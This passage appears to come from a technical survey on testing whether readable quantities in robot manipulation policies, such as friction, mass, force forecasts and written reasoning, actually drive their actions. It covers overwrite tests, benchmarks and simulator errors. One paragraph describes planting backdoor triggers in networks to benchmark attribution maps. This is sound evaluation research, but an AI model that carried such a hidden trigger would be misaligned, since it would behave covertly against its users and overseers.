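The complete system succeeded in 90.1 per cent of simulated trials, and none of the alternatives exceeded 40 per cent. A single policy that received its recent observations succeeded in 35.4 per cent, and in 34.8 per cent with an added side output for the puck's properties. Another alternative passed property estimates to a policy trained on true values, but it succeeded in only 33.7 per cent because that policy had never learned to poke. Much of the complete system's advantage therefore came from its separate poking policy, without which using a readable estimate to choose actions was not enough.

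On a real arm, the researchers tested pucks that slid on ball bearings, nylon and aluminium. The friction estimates settled at 0.09, 0.12 and 0.15, and the robot hit the target in eight of nine trials. This suggests that the estimates were useful, but the researchers report no independent friction measurements for these pucks. An estimator trained in simulation finds the value that makes the simulator reproduce the observed motion, and this value can compensate for errors in the simulator. A tilting board could check the estimates, since a puck with a coefficient of 0.12 should keep sliding at constant speed on a slope of about 7 degrees.

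Pucks with an off-centre mass exposed such an error. The estimates of the centre of mass were inaccurate, and the exploration failed. Aoyama and colleagues think this happened because the simulator treats the contact between puck and table as a point, while a real puck rubs over its whole lower surface. The uncertainty stayed above its threshold, which signalled that the estimate was unreliable.

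### Weighing and squeezing by formula

A robot can also measure a property with an explicit procedure. In *PhysCaP*, Lin, Chen and colleagues (2026) use a language model to write short programs for a robot arm. The programs can call one procedure that weighs an object and another that squeezes it.

To weigh an object, the arm makes a fixed 15 cm lift with an empty gripper and again with the object, and records the torque at each joint. With Δτ for the list of differences between the two lifts, the mass is

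m = J·Δτ / (g |J|²)

where J lists the torque that each joint needs to hold up 1 N at the gripper. For an arm with two joints, J might be 0.3 and 0.1 newton-metres per newton. If the object adds 0.6 and 0.2 newton-metres, the formula gives a load of 2 N, or about 200 g. To measure stiffness, the gripper closes on the object and the program divides the increase in force by the distance the fingers moved. It then converts the result to one of five levels.

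Lin and colleagues checked both procedures against known references. For five objects weighing between 13 and 963 g, the mass estimates were off by 38.1 g on average. That error is small enough to tell an empty drink can from the lightest full one they tested, which weighed 193 g more, but far too large for the 13 g object. They set the stiffness levels with calibrated springs. Over 50 squeezes each, a ripe avocado was rated level 2 and two unripe ones levels 4 and 5.

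They also asked a vision-language model to estimate the masses. Its average error ranged from 134.5 to 217.4 g, depending on its inputs, and giving it the joint torques did not significantly improve its estimates. These estimates were also in grams, so a number with a physical unit is not necessarily a measurement.

In the can task, the program treats any can below 100 g as empty, so anyone can trace its decision about a weighed can to a reading. Before the weighing, a separate language model call rules out implausible candidates, such as sealed cans, by their appearance in the camera image rather than their weight. This call reduced the average number of weighings from 3.75 to two and the average time from 368 to 257 seconds.

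In a simulated version with four cups, the system found the empty one in 78 per cent of trials, compared with 4 per cent for π0.5 and 23 per cent for MolmoAct2, another VLA. The simulator supplied the true mass after each proper lift, and the researchers used public versions of the VLAs without training them to weigh objects. The comparison therefore shows the value of knowing the mass, but is little evidence of how well the weighing procedure works.

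### Forecasts of force and touch

A policy can also predict its next sensor readings. In *ForceLDM*, Tang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a VLA to predict future forces without outputting them.

They trained two copies of the policy side by side. The teacher receives upcoming wrench readings and an image of how the scene is about to move, both of which are available only in recordings. The student receives the present camera images, joint readings and recent wrenches. It learns to reproduce the demonstrated actions and to make part of its internal state resemble the teacher's. The researchers discarded the teacher after training.

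Once trained, the policy does not output forces. Tang and colleagues trained a probe to decode force from the policy's internal state, to test whether the policy had learned to anticipate contact. During a USB insertion, the decoded force followed the main rises and falls of the measured force but not its fast noise. They show this as a curve for one insertion and give no average error in newtons. The policy does not use the probe's output to choose actions.

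*TacForeSight* (Zang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a policy that receives a prediction of touch readings at every step. The robot has a touch sensor on each of two fingertips and a force sensor at the wrist. A world model compresses the touch readings into a code and predicts how that code will change, using the wrist readings as a further input. In the researchers' recordings of a bulb insertion, the wrist readings changed before the fingertips registered much. A version trained without the predicted code scored 65 per cent instead of 100 on wiping a vase, and 15 per cent instead of 85 when someone changed the vase's height during the run.

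The forecast therefore helps the policy, but an engineer can't compare it directly with an instrument's reading because the code has no unit. Adding the wrench reduced the mean squared prediction error from 0.027 to 0.017 on the code's arbitrary scale. Zang and colleagues also don't give the error of a forecast that repeats the present code, and that error could be small whenever contact changes slowly. To express the forecast in millimetres of fingertip deformation, an engineer would have to train a decoder and check its accuracy separately.

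### Choosing where to press and where to move

Fang and colleagues' force network outputs instructions in physical terms for a hybrid force-position controller. It predicts a set of axes at the robot's hand, a mask that selects the axes to control by force, and the force to apply along them. When the robot scrapes a sticker off a table, the mask selects only the axis that points into the table. If the mask selects no axis, the vision network controls the robot.

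The training targets come from human demonstrations, but those contain only motion and force, so the researchers had to recover the axes. With a rigid, frictionless surface this would be easy, because the force would be at right angles to the motion. In practice, friction adds a force along the motion, or the surface gives way along the push. For a task dominated by friction, they remove from the measured force f the part that lies along the direction of motion u:

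f* = f − (f·u) u

If a scraper presses down with 35 N and friction adds 10.5 N along the table, the measured force tilts 17 degrees from the vertical. Subtracting the friction makes it vertical again. If the surface gives way instead, the method keeps the direction of the force and corrects the motion.

On the sticker task, the correct force axis is vertical, so the researchers could check the recovered axes. Their method was off by more than 20 degrees in 3.6 per cent of cases, compared with 4.9 per cent for a simpler method that uses the measured force directly. But when they trained the policy on axes from the simpler method, success fell from nine of ten trials to five. The 20-degree limit may be too loose to catch the errors that mattered. The 17-degree tilt in the example would pass as correct, yet a controller pressing with 35 N along that axis would direct about 10 N along the table.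 Both error rates are also for the training targets, and the axes that the network predicts during a run could be less accurate.

Unlike a saliency score, the predicted force is a command that a force sensor can check within a fraction of a second. An engineer can see from it what the robot is trying to do, but not why the network predicted 35 N, because the network does not estimate friction or glue strength separately.

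### How information gets around the number

Leakage occurs when the action draws on information that the readable quantity doesn't appear to contain. This information can bypass the quantity. In Zang and colleagues' system, for instance, the policy adds the forecast to the present touch code and also receives camera images, so it could respond to a slip without using the forecast. Fang and colleagues' network predicts the hand's path separately from the axes and the force, so only part of the action depends on them. *Tac2Pix* (Luo, Wu and colleagues, 2026) draws touch readings onto the camera image as bright spots at the points of contact. A viewer can read the picture, but the policy also receives the raw readings, which allows a similar bypass.

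An estimate of a physical quantity can also encode other information. Suppose an engineer trains the box-pushing policy and its mass estimator together and rewards them mainly for good pushes. If the policy pushes a little too gently, the estimator can compensate by outputting 2.4 kg for a 2 kg box. It could also output slightly different masses for red and blue boxes of equal weight, so that the policy can treat them differently. The output would still look like a mass in kilograms, but weighing the box would reveal the error. If replacing the estimate with the true mass makes the pushes worse, the policy had come to depend on the other information in the estimate.

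Aoyama and colleagues' training method does little to encourage this in the estimator. The striking policy is trained first, on true values, and the estimator is then trained only to match true values. Training the two together might produce better strikes, but it would remove this safeguard.

A policy that estimates friction before pushing a box still needs camera images to find the box, so some information must bypass the estimate. It is reasonable to require that information about friction affect the push only through the estimate, while information about position may arrive by other routes.

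### Doubling the friction

The most direct test is to overwrite the policy's estimate during a run while keeping the object and everything else the same. The action should then change by the amount that mechanics requires for the new value.

For the nylon puck, the experimenter could replace the friction estimate of 0.12 with 0.24, which is still within the training range of 0.05 to 0.3. According to the sliding formula, the puck should then leave the pusher 1.41 times as fast. Since its real friction hasn't changed, it should slide twice as far and miss the target. Changing only the mass estimate is a useful control. The policy commands the pusher's speed, so if the pusher is much heavier than the puck, this change should hardly affect the strike.

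The same test on the box-pushing policy shows how much of the policy's response depends on the estimate. With a 2 kg box and a controller stiffness of 300 N per metre, doubling the estimated friction coefficient from 0.3 to 0.6 should move the hand's target from about 2 cm to 4 cm beyond the face of the box. If the target moves only to 2.5 cm, the policy has made a quarter of the required change. Halving the mass estimate at the same time should cancel the effect, because the force needed to start the box moving depends on the product of its mass and the friction coefficient.

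A weak response may mean either that friction information reaches the action by another route or that the policy uses much the same push for every box. To distinguish them, the experimenter can hold the estimate at its old value and change the real surface under the box. If the push still adapts, friction information is bypassing the estimate.

None of the five systems below has a published test that overwrites the quantity and compares the resulting change in action with mechanics.

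| System | Physical quantity | Route to the action | Check against a measurement | Nearest thing to an overwrite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aoyama and colleagues | friction, mass, restitution, centre of mass | input to the striking policy | true values in simulation; real friction not measured separately | wrong values in simulation, with only success recorded |
| Lin and colleagues | mass, stiffness level | a program compares it with a threshold | known masses and calibrated springs | none |
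| Tang and colleagues | future force, read by a probe | none from the probe's output | curve beside the measured force | none |
| Zang and colleagues | code for future touch, without a unit | input to the policy, beside present touch and images | error on the code's own scale | retraining without the forecast |
| Fang and colleagues | control axes, force in newtons | commands to the controller, beside a separate path | recovered axes against the vertical | retraining with poorer axes |

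Aoyama and colleagues came closest. Success fell when they supplied a wrong friction value, so the strike must have depended on that value. But success would have fallen whether the strike was too fast, too slow or badly aimed. They could have compared the response with the formula by recording the puck's speed as it left the pusher in those simulated trials.

The effect of changing a reading is easy to predict from Lin and colleagues' program. If the reading is changed from 20 g to 300 g, the can no longer counts as empty. In Fang and colleagues' system, doubling the commanded force should double the measured force if the controller works. That would confirm the last step, from command to contact, without testing how the network produced the command.

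### Reasoning written in words

Some VLAs write a few sentences before they act, such as "the box is heavy, so push harder". This text is also an intermediate output, and people can read it without training. Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, distinguish faithful reasoning from functional reasoning, which only has to improve the action. They tested only driving models, which plan a car's path from camera images.

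They first compared a driving model called Alpamayo before and after further training by reward, using 200 scenes. The later version often planned a better path even where its written reasoning was no better or had become worse. Better driving is therefore weak evidence that the written reasoning describes what produced the path.

Foutter and colleagues define faithfulness with an overwrite test. Their driving model describes the scene, justifies a manoeuvre, names it and then plans a path. If someone replaces "keep lane" with "turn right", the path must turn right, and the model must not be able to recover the original plan directly from the camera image. They consider this test impractical as a training objective, so they instead trained a second model to judge whether the steps agree with one another, with the image and with the path, and rewarded the driving model for agreement.

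They prove under idealised assumptions that agreement is necessary for faithfulness, but it isn't sufficient. A model can choose a path from the image alone and still write a justification that matches it. Likewise, a robot that writes "the box is heavy" and then pushes hard may have based the push on the box's colour. Changing the sentence to "the box is light" would help to show whether the push depended on the text. A lighter box needs a gentler push, but the word "light" doesn't specify how much gentler. If the text gave the required force as 6 N and the experimenter changed it to 3 N, the size of the response could be tested too.

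On German roads, 61.4 per cent of outputs were fully consistent when training rewarded agreement, compared with 43.4 per cent when training used path accuracy alone. The language model Gemini both judged these outputs and supplied the labels for the reward, so part of the gain may reflect Gemini's particular errors.

The researchers also added hazards such as a fallen cyclist to 66 images. Their model responded correctly in both text and path in about five scenes (7.6 per cent), against about three (4.5 per cent) for the model trained on accuracy alone. Changing the image can alter the text and the path independently, so even a large difference wouldn't show that the text produced the path. No car drove the planned paths, so errors could not build up as they would on a road.

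Their strictest version of faithfulness would be hard to apply to contact tasks. It requires the path to depend only on the last written step, but an ordinary sentence doesn't give the position of a hole to a fraction of a millimetre. So a robot inserting a plug has to keep using its cameras and force sensor while it moves.

### What readable structure costs

Training a policy to predict readable quantities can make it worse at its task. Tang and colleagues' original policy learned to resemble its teacher's internal state, and they compared it with a version that predicted the future wrench and scene motion directly. Over three tasks, including trials with unfamiliar objects and conditions, the original averaged 85.1 per cent success and the direct version averaged 62.1 per cent. They suspect that the direct version also learned to predict sensor noise and irrelevant detail.

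Making the predictions readable doesn't account for all of that 23-point difference. The direct version still did better on average than one with no training on the future, which reached 42.8 per cent, but the direct version did worse at flipping boxes. It also made its predictions alongside the action and didn't use them to determine it, so the experiment doesn't show what would happen if the action had to be computed from a predicted force. A simpler target, such as the peak force over the next second, might avoid much of the noise.

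Accuracy fell less in the driving experiment. Average path error rose from 4.17 to 4.32, or about 4 per cent, when the researchers rewarded agreement as well as accuracy. Lin and colleagues' robot is slow, taking more than four minutes to find and move one empty can. Aoyama and colleagues' robot pokes the puck for less than 1.2 seconds on average.

Supporters of readable structure can argue that it often improves performance. Fang and colleagues' robot scored 65 per cent at plugging in a car charger, a task that takes about 160 N of force, with half credit for partial insertion. No other policy they tested scored above 10 per cent. When they replaced the box in the flipping task with six unfamiliar objects, their policy succeeded in 23 of 30 trials, compared with 12 for the best alternative. In tests on a real robot with a partly covered camera view, Luo and colleagues' touch pictures raised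 the success rate by 26.7 percentage points over the best method that combined touch and vision in hidden features.

These gains show that readable structure and good performance are compatible, but they don't isolate the effect of readability. Fang and colleagues' policy also reacts to force 50 times a second and uses a controller that regulates force directly. A fairer comparison would keep both features and have the network send the controller an unlabelled code instead of axes and forces in newtons.

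Task success also depends on which properties the designer requires the policy to estimate accurately. When Aoyama and colleagues applied the strictest accuracy threshold to every property of the puck, the poking policy reached the required accuracy in 8 per cent of trials, and overall success fell to 2.9 per cent. With the loosest threshold for every property, overall success was 47.3 per cent. The version with 90.1 per cent overall success estimated friction and the centre of mass closely, but made larger errors in properties that mattered less to the strike. An engineer can therefore cite its friction estimate as a reason for a strike, but not all of its other estimates are reliable measurements of the puck.

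## Testing an explanation against known mechanics

An experimenter can overwrite a friction estimate only if the policy outputs one. Most policies don't, but the experimenter can still change the friction itself and check whether the policy's behavior changes as the explanation predicts.

The experimenter first turns the explanation into a prediction about a new run. For example, "The policy noticed that the box had started to slide" becomes "if the box starts to slide later, the policy will ease off later by the same amount". The experimenter then changes one physical parameter, keeps the scene looking the same, and compares the policy's response with what the mechanics requires. If the response fits, the experimenter disturbs one sensor at a time to find out which signal the response depends on. The prediction has to come before the run. In Polak's study of slipping fingertips, a bright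 edge and a bright centre could both count as successes because he had not chosen between them beforehand.

### A push that slowly gets harder

Suppose a policy pushes a 0.56 kg box with a force that rises by 0.5 N per second, and eases off when the box starts to slide. With a friction coefficient of 0.3, the box starts to slide at 1.65 N, 3.3 seconds after the push begins. If the controller's stiffness is 300 N per metre, the hand's target at that moment is 5.5 mm beyond the face of the box.

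An observer could say the policy eased off because the box moved, because the force reached 1.65 N, or because 3.3 seconds had passed. If every training run used this box, this table and this rate, all three rules fit the recordings equally well. The network may have learned any of them, and repeating the same run would not show which.

Raising the friction coefficient to 0.5 distinguishes the first explanation from the other two. The box now starts to slide at 2.75 N, after 5.5 seconds. A policy that responds to motion keeps pushing until then, while a policy that follows either of the other rules eases off at 3.3 seconds, before the box has moved. Returning the coefficient to 0.3 and doubling the rate to 1 N per second distinguishes the other two explanations from each other.

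| The policy eases off when | Friction 0.3, 0.5 N/s | Friction 0.5, 0.5 N/s | Friction 0.3, 1 N/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| the box moves | 3.3 s | 5.5 s | 1.65 s |
| the force reaches 1.65 N | 3.3 s | 3.3 s | 1.65 s |
| 3.3 seconds have passed | 3.3 s | 3.3 s | 3.3 s |

Making both changes at once would separate all three rules in a single condition, at 2.75, 1.65 and 3.3 seconds. But the gap between motion and time would shrink to about half a second, and a result of 2.2 seconds would be hard to interpret. Changing one thing at a time also shows how strongly the policy responds to it. If the policy eases off at 4.4 seconds on the rougher surface, it has made half the required change, a slope ratio of 0.5.

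To keep the scene the same, the experimenter can stick a rougher sheet of the same thickness and weight to the underside of the box, where no camera sees it. In some runs, the experimenter should replace the sheet with an identical one. If the policy's timing also changes in those runs, handling the box has altered something else, such as its starting position.

The simplest way to double the rate is to double the controller's stiffness, because the policy can then issue the same commands as before. However, this test can't distinguish a policy that eases off at a set time from one that eases off when its target is 5.5 mm deep, which is a fourth possible explanation. At the higher stiffness, the force reaches 1.65 N at half that depth, but the target still takes 3.3 seconds to reach 5.5 mm, so both policies would ease off at 3.3 seconds. Restoring the normal stiffness and starting the push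 with the target already 2 mm deep would separate them, because the policy that follows depth would ease off at 2.1 seconds and the one that follows time would still ease off at 3.3 seconds.

### Which signal carries the effect

Suppose the policy passes the friction test and eases off at 5.5 seconds on the rougher surface. It has responded to the box starting to slide, but several signals change at that moment. The cameras show the box moving, and the joint readings show the hand moving with it. The force reading usually falls too, because on most surfaces it takes more force to start a box sliding than to keep it sliding. If the coefficient of friction drops from 0.3 to 0.25 once the box slides, friction falls by 0.27 N.

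Delaying the displacement signal by 0.2 seconds, about three of the policy's time steps, helps distinguish a policy that responds to motion from one that responds to the drop in force. The first will ease off 0.2 seconds later than usual, and the second will ease off at the usual time. The delay has to cover both the images and the joint readings, since either could reveal the motion. It should affect only the policy's copy of the joint readings, because the low-level controller needs live ones to keep the force steady.

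A second set of runs delays the force signal instead:

| The policy eases off on | Displacement delayed | Force delayed |
|---|---|---|
| motion | 0.2 s later | no change |
| the drop in force | no change | 0.2 s later |
| whichever comes first | little or no change | little or no change |
| both together | 0.2 s later | 0.2 s later |

If neither delay has an effect, the policy may be using whichever signal arrives first. Delaying both at once should then make it late.

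For 0.2 seconds after the box breaks loose, the policy receives a falling force while the delayed images still show the box motionless, which is a mild case of the physically impossible inputs described earlier. There is no conflict before then, because a delayed image of a motionless box is the same as a live one. Delays that already occur in the training recordings would be even safer.

The delays also can't replace the friction test. While the force is rising, a reading that is 0.2 seconds old is 0.1 N too low, so a policy with a fixed threshold of 1.65 N would also ease off 0.2 seconds late. Someone who ran only the sensor test could mistake this policy for one that detects the drop. The friction test alone would show that the policy follows the physics, but not whether it would still do so with a covered camera or a broken force sensor.

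### Seven tasks with a hidden variable

*ForceHarness* (Sun, Ma and colleagues, 2026) introduces HiddenPhys, a benchmark of seven simulated tasks in which the deciding physical variable is hidden. The instruction for each task gives the variable's range but not its value.

The main tests used two general-purpose models with no training on these tasks, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. The model receives object positions as text, with slight errors, and calls tools such as "lift" or "pull" one at a time. Each tool regulates force automatically, stops at a contact event, and returns quantities such as mass in kilograms. In the control condition, the model can still use tools to move the hand but has no force regulation or force readings. The table shows the number of successes in 20 attempts at each task.

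| Task | Hidden variable | Astra, no force | Astra, force | Fable, no force | Fable, force |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sort a cube by weight | 0.15 or 0.60 kg | 17 | 20 | 10 | 20 |
| Sort a bar by balance | centre of mass, centred or 4 cm off | 10 | 20 | 18 | 20 |
| Wipe a table | table height | 16 | 20 | 17 | 20 |
| Stack two cubes | height of the lower cube | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Insert a peg | position of the hole | 1 | 15 | 3 | 15 |
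| Open a latched door | angle at which the latch releases | 13 | 20 | 18 | 20 |
| Test a stuck door | locked, or stiff and freed at 6–11 N | 10 | 20 | 10 | 20 |
| Total of 140 | | 87 | 135 | 96 | 135 |

Hand-written controllers that use force succeeded in 136 attempts. Policies trained on about 200 demonstrations per task succeeded in 65 to 83, and adding force to their inputs did not consistently improve their results.

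The results without force readings show that other signals can reveal a hidden variable. A heavy cube makes the hand sag by 2 to 3 mm and a light one by 1 mm, which may be how Astra put 17 of 20 cubes in the right zone without any force reading. In the wiping task, the scene description lists only the remaining spots, so when a spot disappears from the list, the hand must have pressed hard enough. Sun and colleagues point out both cues and chose to leave them in.

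They see no leak for the bar because Astra gave the same answer every time without force readings. But Fable put the bar in the right zone 18 times out of 20 without them, and guessing would do that well only about 2 times in 10,000. Some cue other than a force reading must have reached Fable, perhaps a slight change in the position of the loaded hand.

In the stuck-door task, doing nothing counts as a success whenever the door is locked. Ten of one trained policy's 11 successes were on locked doors. The control version of Astra judged all 20 doors correctly but failed on the ten locked ones, because it pulled their handles with about 25 N while probing, above the damage limit of 15 N. So whether a robot succeeds at this task doesn't show whether it identified the cause.

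Even where force clearly helped, the success rate doesn't show which part of the system used it. In one comparison using GPT-6.1 Sol, another OpenAI model, the tools still regulated force but the model received only short reports of contact events. Its success rate rose from 63 to 77 per cent, but its share of correct judgements about weight, balance and locked doors stayed about the same (73 and 70 per cent). The gain came from the tools, so an explanation that credited the model's reasoning would be wrong. When the model also received the force numbers, all its judgements were correct.

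The models also give reasons in words, which can be checked against the simulator's records. In one run, GPT-6.1 Sol concluded that a door was locked because it "did not rotate under a controlled 12 N pull", which is more than the 11 N that frees the stiffest door. The tool had reported a mean pull of only 8.8 N, but that average included the time when the force was still building up. The record shows a peak of 12.6 N, so the model's physical claim was right. However, the model had also requested a 12 N pull, and may simply have repeated that number. An experimenter could test this by keeping the request at 12 N and changing the reported measurements, or by changing the force that frees the door.

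Sun and colleagues changed the hidden ranges in four tasks and updated the numbers in the models' instructions. With force, Astra's successes in 80 attempts fell from 75 to 69, and Fable's fell from 75 to 71. These results rule out some explanations, such as a memorised answer for a 0.60 kg cube, but not others. The new cubes weighed 0.30 and 0.45 kg, so the midpoint between them was still 0.375 kg. A system with a fixed threshold at that midpoint would therefore pass as easily as one that had worked out a new threshold from the instruction. Masses of 0.45 and 0.75 kg would have distinguished these two systems.

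### Benchmarks with planted causes

HiddenPhys controls what determines success in the world, but not which cue the model relies on. Some benchmarks for saliency maps do control the cue, and then score whether the map highlights it. This avoids using human annotations as the correct answer, which *Logic Traps in Evaluating Attribution Scores* (2021) describes as a mistake.

*Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance* (Yang, 2019) provides models for which the relative importance of features is known. The benchmark takes a feature that matters more to one model than to another and checks whether the attribution maps differ accordingly, so it doesn't need an exact correct score for the feature. Some methods were more likely than others to mark unimportant features as important.

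Researchers can also plant a cause with a backdoor. During training, they add a pattern to some inputs and teach the network to give a fixed output whenever the pattern appears. A faithful map should then highlight the pattern. *A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024) warns that a map's score also depends on how researchers process the map and which output they choose to explain. The choice of output is a bigger problem for a robot policy, because every direction of movement is a separate output.

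Researchers can also use planted causes to check the usual tests of faithfulness. *AttributionLab* (2023) ranked eight attribution methods by how well their maps matched a built-in answer, then by three tests that don't need one. These were deletion, insertion and Sensitivity-N, which compares attribution scores with how much removing groups of inputs changes the output. The correlation with the ranking from the built-in answer was 0.47 for deletion, 0.02 for insertion and 0.65 for Sensitivity-N. With only eight methods, even 0.65 could be due to chance. Integrated Gradients ranked first on both deletion and insertion but seventh against the built-in answer.

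This result weakens any ranking based only on a deletion test, including Polak's for touch images. But it comes from one artificial setting, and a different network might give a different order.

These benchmarks were not designed for robots that are guided by touch during contact, but one that is could be built from the box push. A programmed demonstrator could ease off when the box moves in the first set of recordings, when the force reaches 1.65 N in the second set, and after 3.3 seconds in the third. The recordings would have to vary the friction and the rate of the push, since otherwise all three sets would be identical. After training one policy on each set, the experimenter would first use the tests above to confirm that each network had learned its planted rule. Then a saliency method should give force a high score in the second policy and a low score in the third, where force is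 present but irrelevant.

### When the simulator is wrong

The comparisons so far assume that the mechanics are known, which is true in simulation only to the extent that the simulator computes contact correctly. *Contact Models in Robotics* found that some common approximations can severely widen the gap between simulation and reality.

In *When the Simulator Fails, Not the Policy*, Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2026) traced one such error through a widely used benchmark. In one run, a policy places a can in a basket and lets go. In one 4-millisecond physics step, the can's speed jumps from 0.2 to 22 metres per second, although no part of the robot is touching it. The can flies out of the basket, and the benchmark records a failure.

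The cause was a false contact. The physics engine, PhysX, calculated that the can overlapped the basket wall by about 2 cm, although the two surfaces were typically 15 mm apart. A fixed threshold in the collision calculation mishandled the small triangles that make up thin walls. The engine then removed the imaginary overlap in one step, which threw the can out. Of the policy's 44 failures on five tasks with thin-walled containers, 40 contained such an event. With a smaller threshold, the policy succeeded in 98 of 100 new runs, compared with 89 before.

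If a researcher had looked inside the network for the reason it "threw" the can, a saliency map would have highlighted something, and a probe might well have found activations that predict the failures, because the failures depend on where the can lies in the basket. The researcher would then have described a policy error that did not happen.

Zhou and colleagues found the error by replaying each run with the same motor commands but one simulator setting changed. This method suits questions about the simulator, but to test an explanation of the policy, the replay has to stop at the moment of the change so that the policy can respond to what follows.

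Another safeguard is to run the test in a second physics engine. The researchers placed the can in the basket in 300 positions, with no robot present. The can flew out in 91 per cent of them in PhysX and in 5 per cent in MuJoCo, which resolves overlaps more gradually. Making MuJoCo resolve overlaps faster raised its figure to 42 per cent. If a policy's apparent response to friction depends on such a setting, it is weak evidence about friction.

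Comparisons with real objects show where simulators are more trustworthy. In *Validating Robotics Simulators on Real-World Impacts*, Acosta, Yang and Posa (2021) fitted three simulators to recordings of a cube tossed onto a table. The simulators reproduced impacts without a bounce surprisingly well but generally failed to reproduce bounces.

A parameter fitted to one kind of contact may not describe another. Fazeli, Zapolsky and colleagues (2017), in *Fundamental Limitations in Performance and Interpretability of Common Planar Rigid-Body Contact Models*, fitted six contact models to recordings of 1,718 drops of a plastic object onto aluminium. The fitted friction coefficients ranged from 0.06 to 0.12, whereas a slope test of the same two materials gave 0.3.

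The researchers think the fitted number compensates for vibration, small deformations and everything else the models leave out. Putting the slope's value into the models made their predictions significantly worse. No model could account for more than 46 per cent of the drops, whatever values its parameters took.

A coefficient of 0.1 from such drops would imply that the 0.56 kg box starts sliding at 0.55 N, after 1.1 seconds. A policy that correctly eased off at 3.3 seconds would then seem to react two seconds late. The slope is the better reference here because, like the push, it is slow and steady. For a policy that strikes or drops objects, a mismatch with any of these models is weak evidence against an explanation.

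### How accurate the measurements are

Tests on a real table avoid the simulator's errors but introduce measurement errors. Friction, for example, is hard to determine precisely. In the repeated pushes that Ma and Rodriguez analysed, the standard deviation was 1.6 to 6.9 per cent of the average for the object's rotation, depending on the surface, and 6.3 to 13.4 per cent for one component of its travel.

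Those figures describe outcomes, but the researchers also fitted a friction law for steel on plywood. It implies a coefficient of about 0.29 in one direction and 0.22 in the opposite one, so the force needed to keep the 0.56 kg box sliding differs by 0.36 N between the two directions. At 0.5 N per second, the force takes 0.7 seconds to rise by that much.

Force sensors also drift. *Automated Continuous Force-Torque Sensor Bias Estimation* (2024) attributes the drift of wrist sensors to temperature, mechanical stress and other factors. In *Model Based In Situ Calibration with Temperature compensation* (2018), the temperature effect looks roughly linear, and the paper corrects for it by adding a sensor-temperature term to the calibration. For torque sensors in a single joint, *Compact Optical Single-axis Joint Torque Sensor Using Redundant Photo-Reflectors and Quadratic-Programming Calibration*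 (2026) reports that an hour of drift with no load produced errors of 0.007 to 0.044 newton-metres. For a hand half a metre from the joint, 0.044 newton-metres corresponds to about 0.09 newtons.

Robots without a wrist sensor do much worse at measuring force. The real arm used by Sun and colleagues estimates force from its joint torques, and the estimate's zero point shifts by a few newtons as the arm moves. The researchers reset the zero before each contact and let the arm relax before reading the force. Relaxing the arm cut the typical difference between consecutive readings, taken while the arm was still, from 1.07 to 0.08 N.

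| Source of error | Size | Equivalent time in the box push |
|---|---|---|
| direction of sliding on plywood | 0.36 N | 0.7 s |
| drift of joint torque sensors over an hour, half a metre from the hand | 0.01–0.09 N | 0.03–0.2 s |
| force estimated from joint torques, arm not relaxed | 1.07 N | 2.1 s |
| force estimated from joint torques, arm relaxed | 0.08 N | 0.16 s |

An error is too large when it could produce the difference the test is meant to detect. Raising the friction coefficient from 0.3 to 0.5 changes the starting force by 1.1 N, or 2.2 seconds, which is much larger than the variation on plywood. Raising it from 0.3 to 0.33 changes the force by only 0.16 N. The experimenter couldn't distinguish a policy that responded to this smaller change from one that didn't, and so couldn't reject either explanation. The force estimate without relaxing is too inaccurate to test even the larger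 change.

The 0.2-second delay test works if the experimenter uses a separate tracker to measure when the box breaks loose in each run, and times the policy's response from that moment. This removes the effect of variation in friction, which would otherwise make the delay too hard to detect, since the force rises by only 0.1 N in 0.2 seconds. If the response time still has a standard deviation of 0.1 seconds across runs, 20 runs with the delay and 20 without give a standard error of about 0.03 seconds for the difference in mean response time.

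An experimenter can use readings from a faulty force sensor to check claims about how the network responds to its input, but not claims about the physical force. For example, if the sensor is off by 2 N, the experimenter can still check whether the policy eases off when its force reading reaches 1.65 N, because the network received the same faulty reading that was recorded. The experimenter can't use that sensor to determine whether the policy eases off when the actual push reaches 1.65 N.

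Comparing measurements can give correct results even when each measurement has a large error. Sun and colleagues' robot arm estimates weight with an uncertainty of 400 g, yet it correctly sorted three identical-looking bottles of 160, 204 and 294 g in all ten attempts because it compared readings within the same run. This equipment can therefore be used to test an explanation such as "it put this bottle on the white plate because it was the heaviest", but not one that gives the bottle's weight as 294 g.

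### Parameters that the motion cannot separate

Better sensors don't help if different values of two parameters produce the same motion. When an object is pushed slowly, its motion depends on the product of mass and friction. *A Probabilistic Model for Planar Sliding of Objects with Unknown Material Properties* (2020) describes the resulting problem in an earlier method, which divides an object into small cells and searches for the mass and friction of each. From slow pushes, the method recovers the product in every cell accurately enough to predict how the object will slide and turn, but its separate estimates of mass and friction can be very far from the true values.

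Sometimes the equations contain more parameters than any sliding motion could determine. The friction law in *Dynamic Model of Planar Sliding* (2018) has one overall coefficient and three factors that scale it, two for sliding in different directions and one for rotation. Doubling the coefficient and halving all three factors leaves the friction unchanged, so the paper estimates three combinations of these parameters instead of all four separately.

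The robot's own mechanics have the same problem. *Reproducible Dynamic Parameter Identification for a Low-Cost Robot Arm* (2026) explains that only certain combinations of the masses and inertias of an arm's parts measurably affect its motion, and that the arm's geometry determines which ones. According to *System Identification under Constraints and Disturbance* (2026), joint friction and link inertia show up only as a combined effect on robots without torque sensors, so it adds measurements of input power and lost energy to help separate them. Both limits matter when the experimenter calculates a contact force from joint torques, because an error in the arm's model then appears as a force on the box.

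A robot's motion can determine what is measurable. In *Force/Torque-Based Kinematic Adaptation for Robotic Manipulation Tasks* (2026), a robot pushed a peg straight into a hole with no commanded rotation. With a stiff controller, the motion carried about 100,000 times less information about the tool's length than about its sideways offset. With a compliant controller, contact rocked the peg slightly, and the ratio fell to about 50. The explanation that a policy corrects for tool length would be nearly untestable with the stiff controller, and difficult but possible to test with the compliant one.

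Engineers who fit simulators to real robots plan the robots' motions in stages. *RoboColiseum* (2026) first moves each joint at constant speed to reveal the effects of friction, then back and forth to reveal those of inertia. For objects, it replays the same robot motion in simulation and adjusts the simulated contact until the result matches the real one. Errors in the camera, the object's shape or its starting position can still distort the fit, so the paper treats the fitted values as "effective simulation parameters" rather than properties of the object. If an explanation agrees with these values, a separate measurement of the object is still needed to check that it holds outside the fitted simulator.

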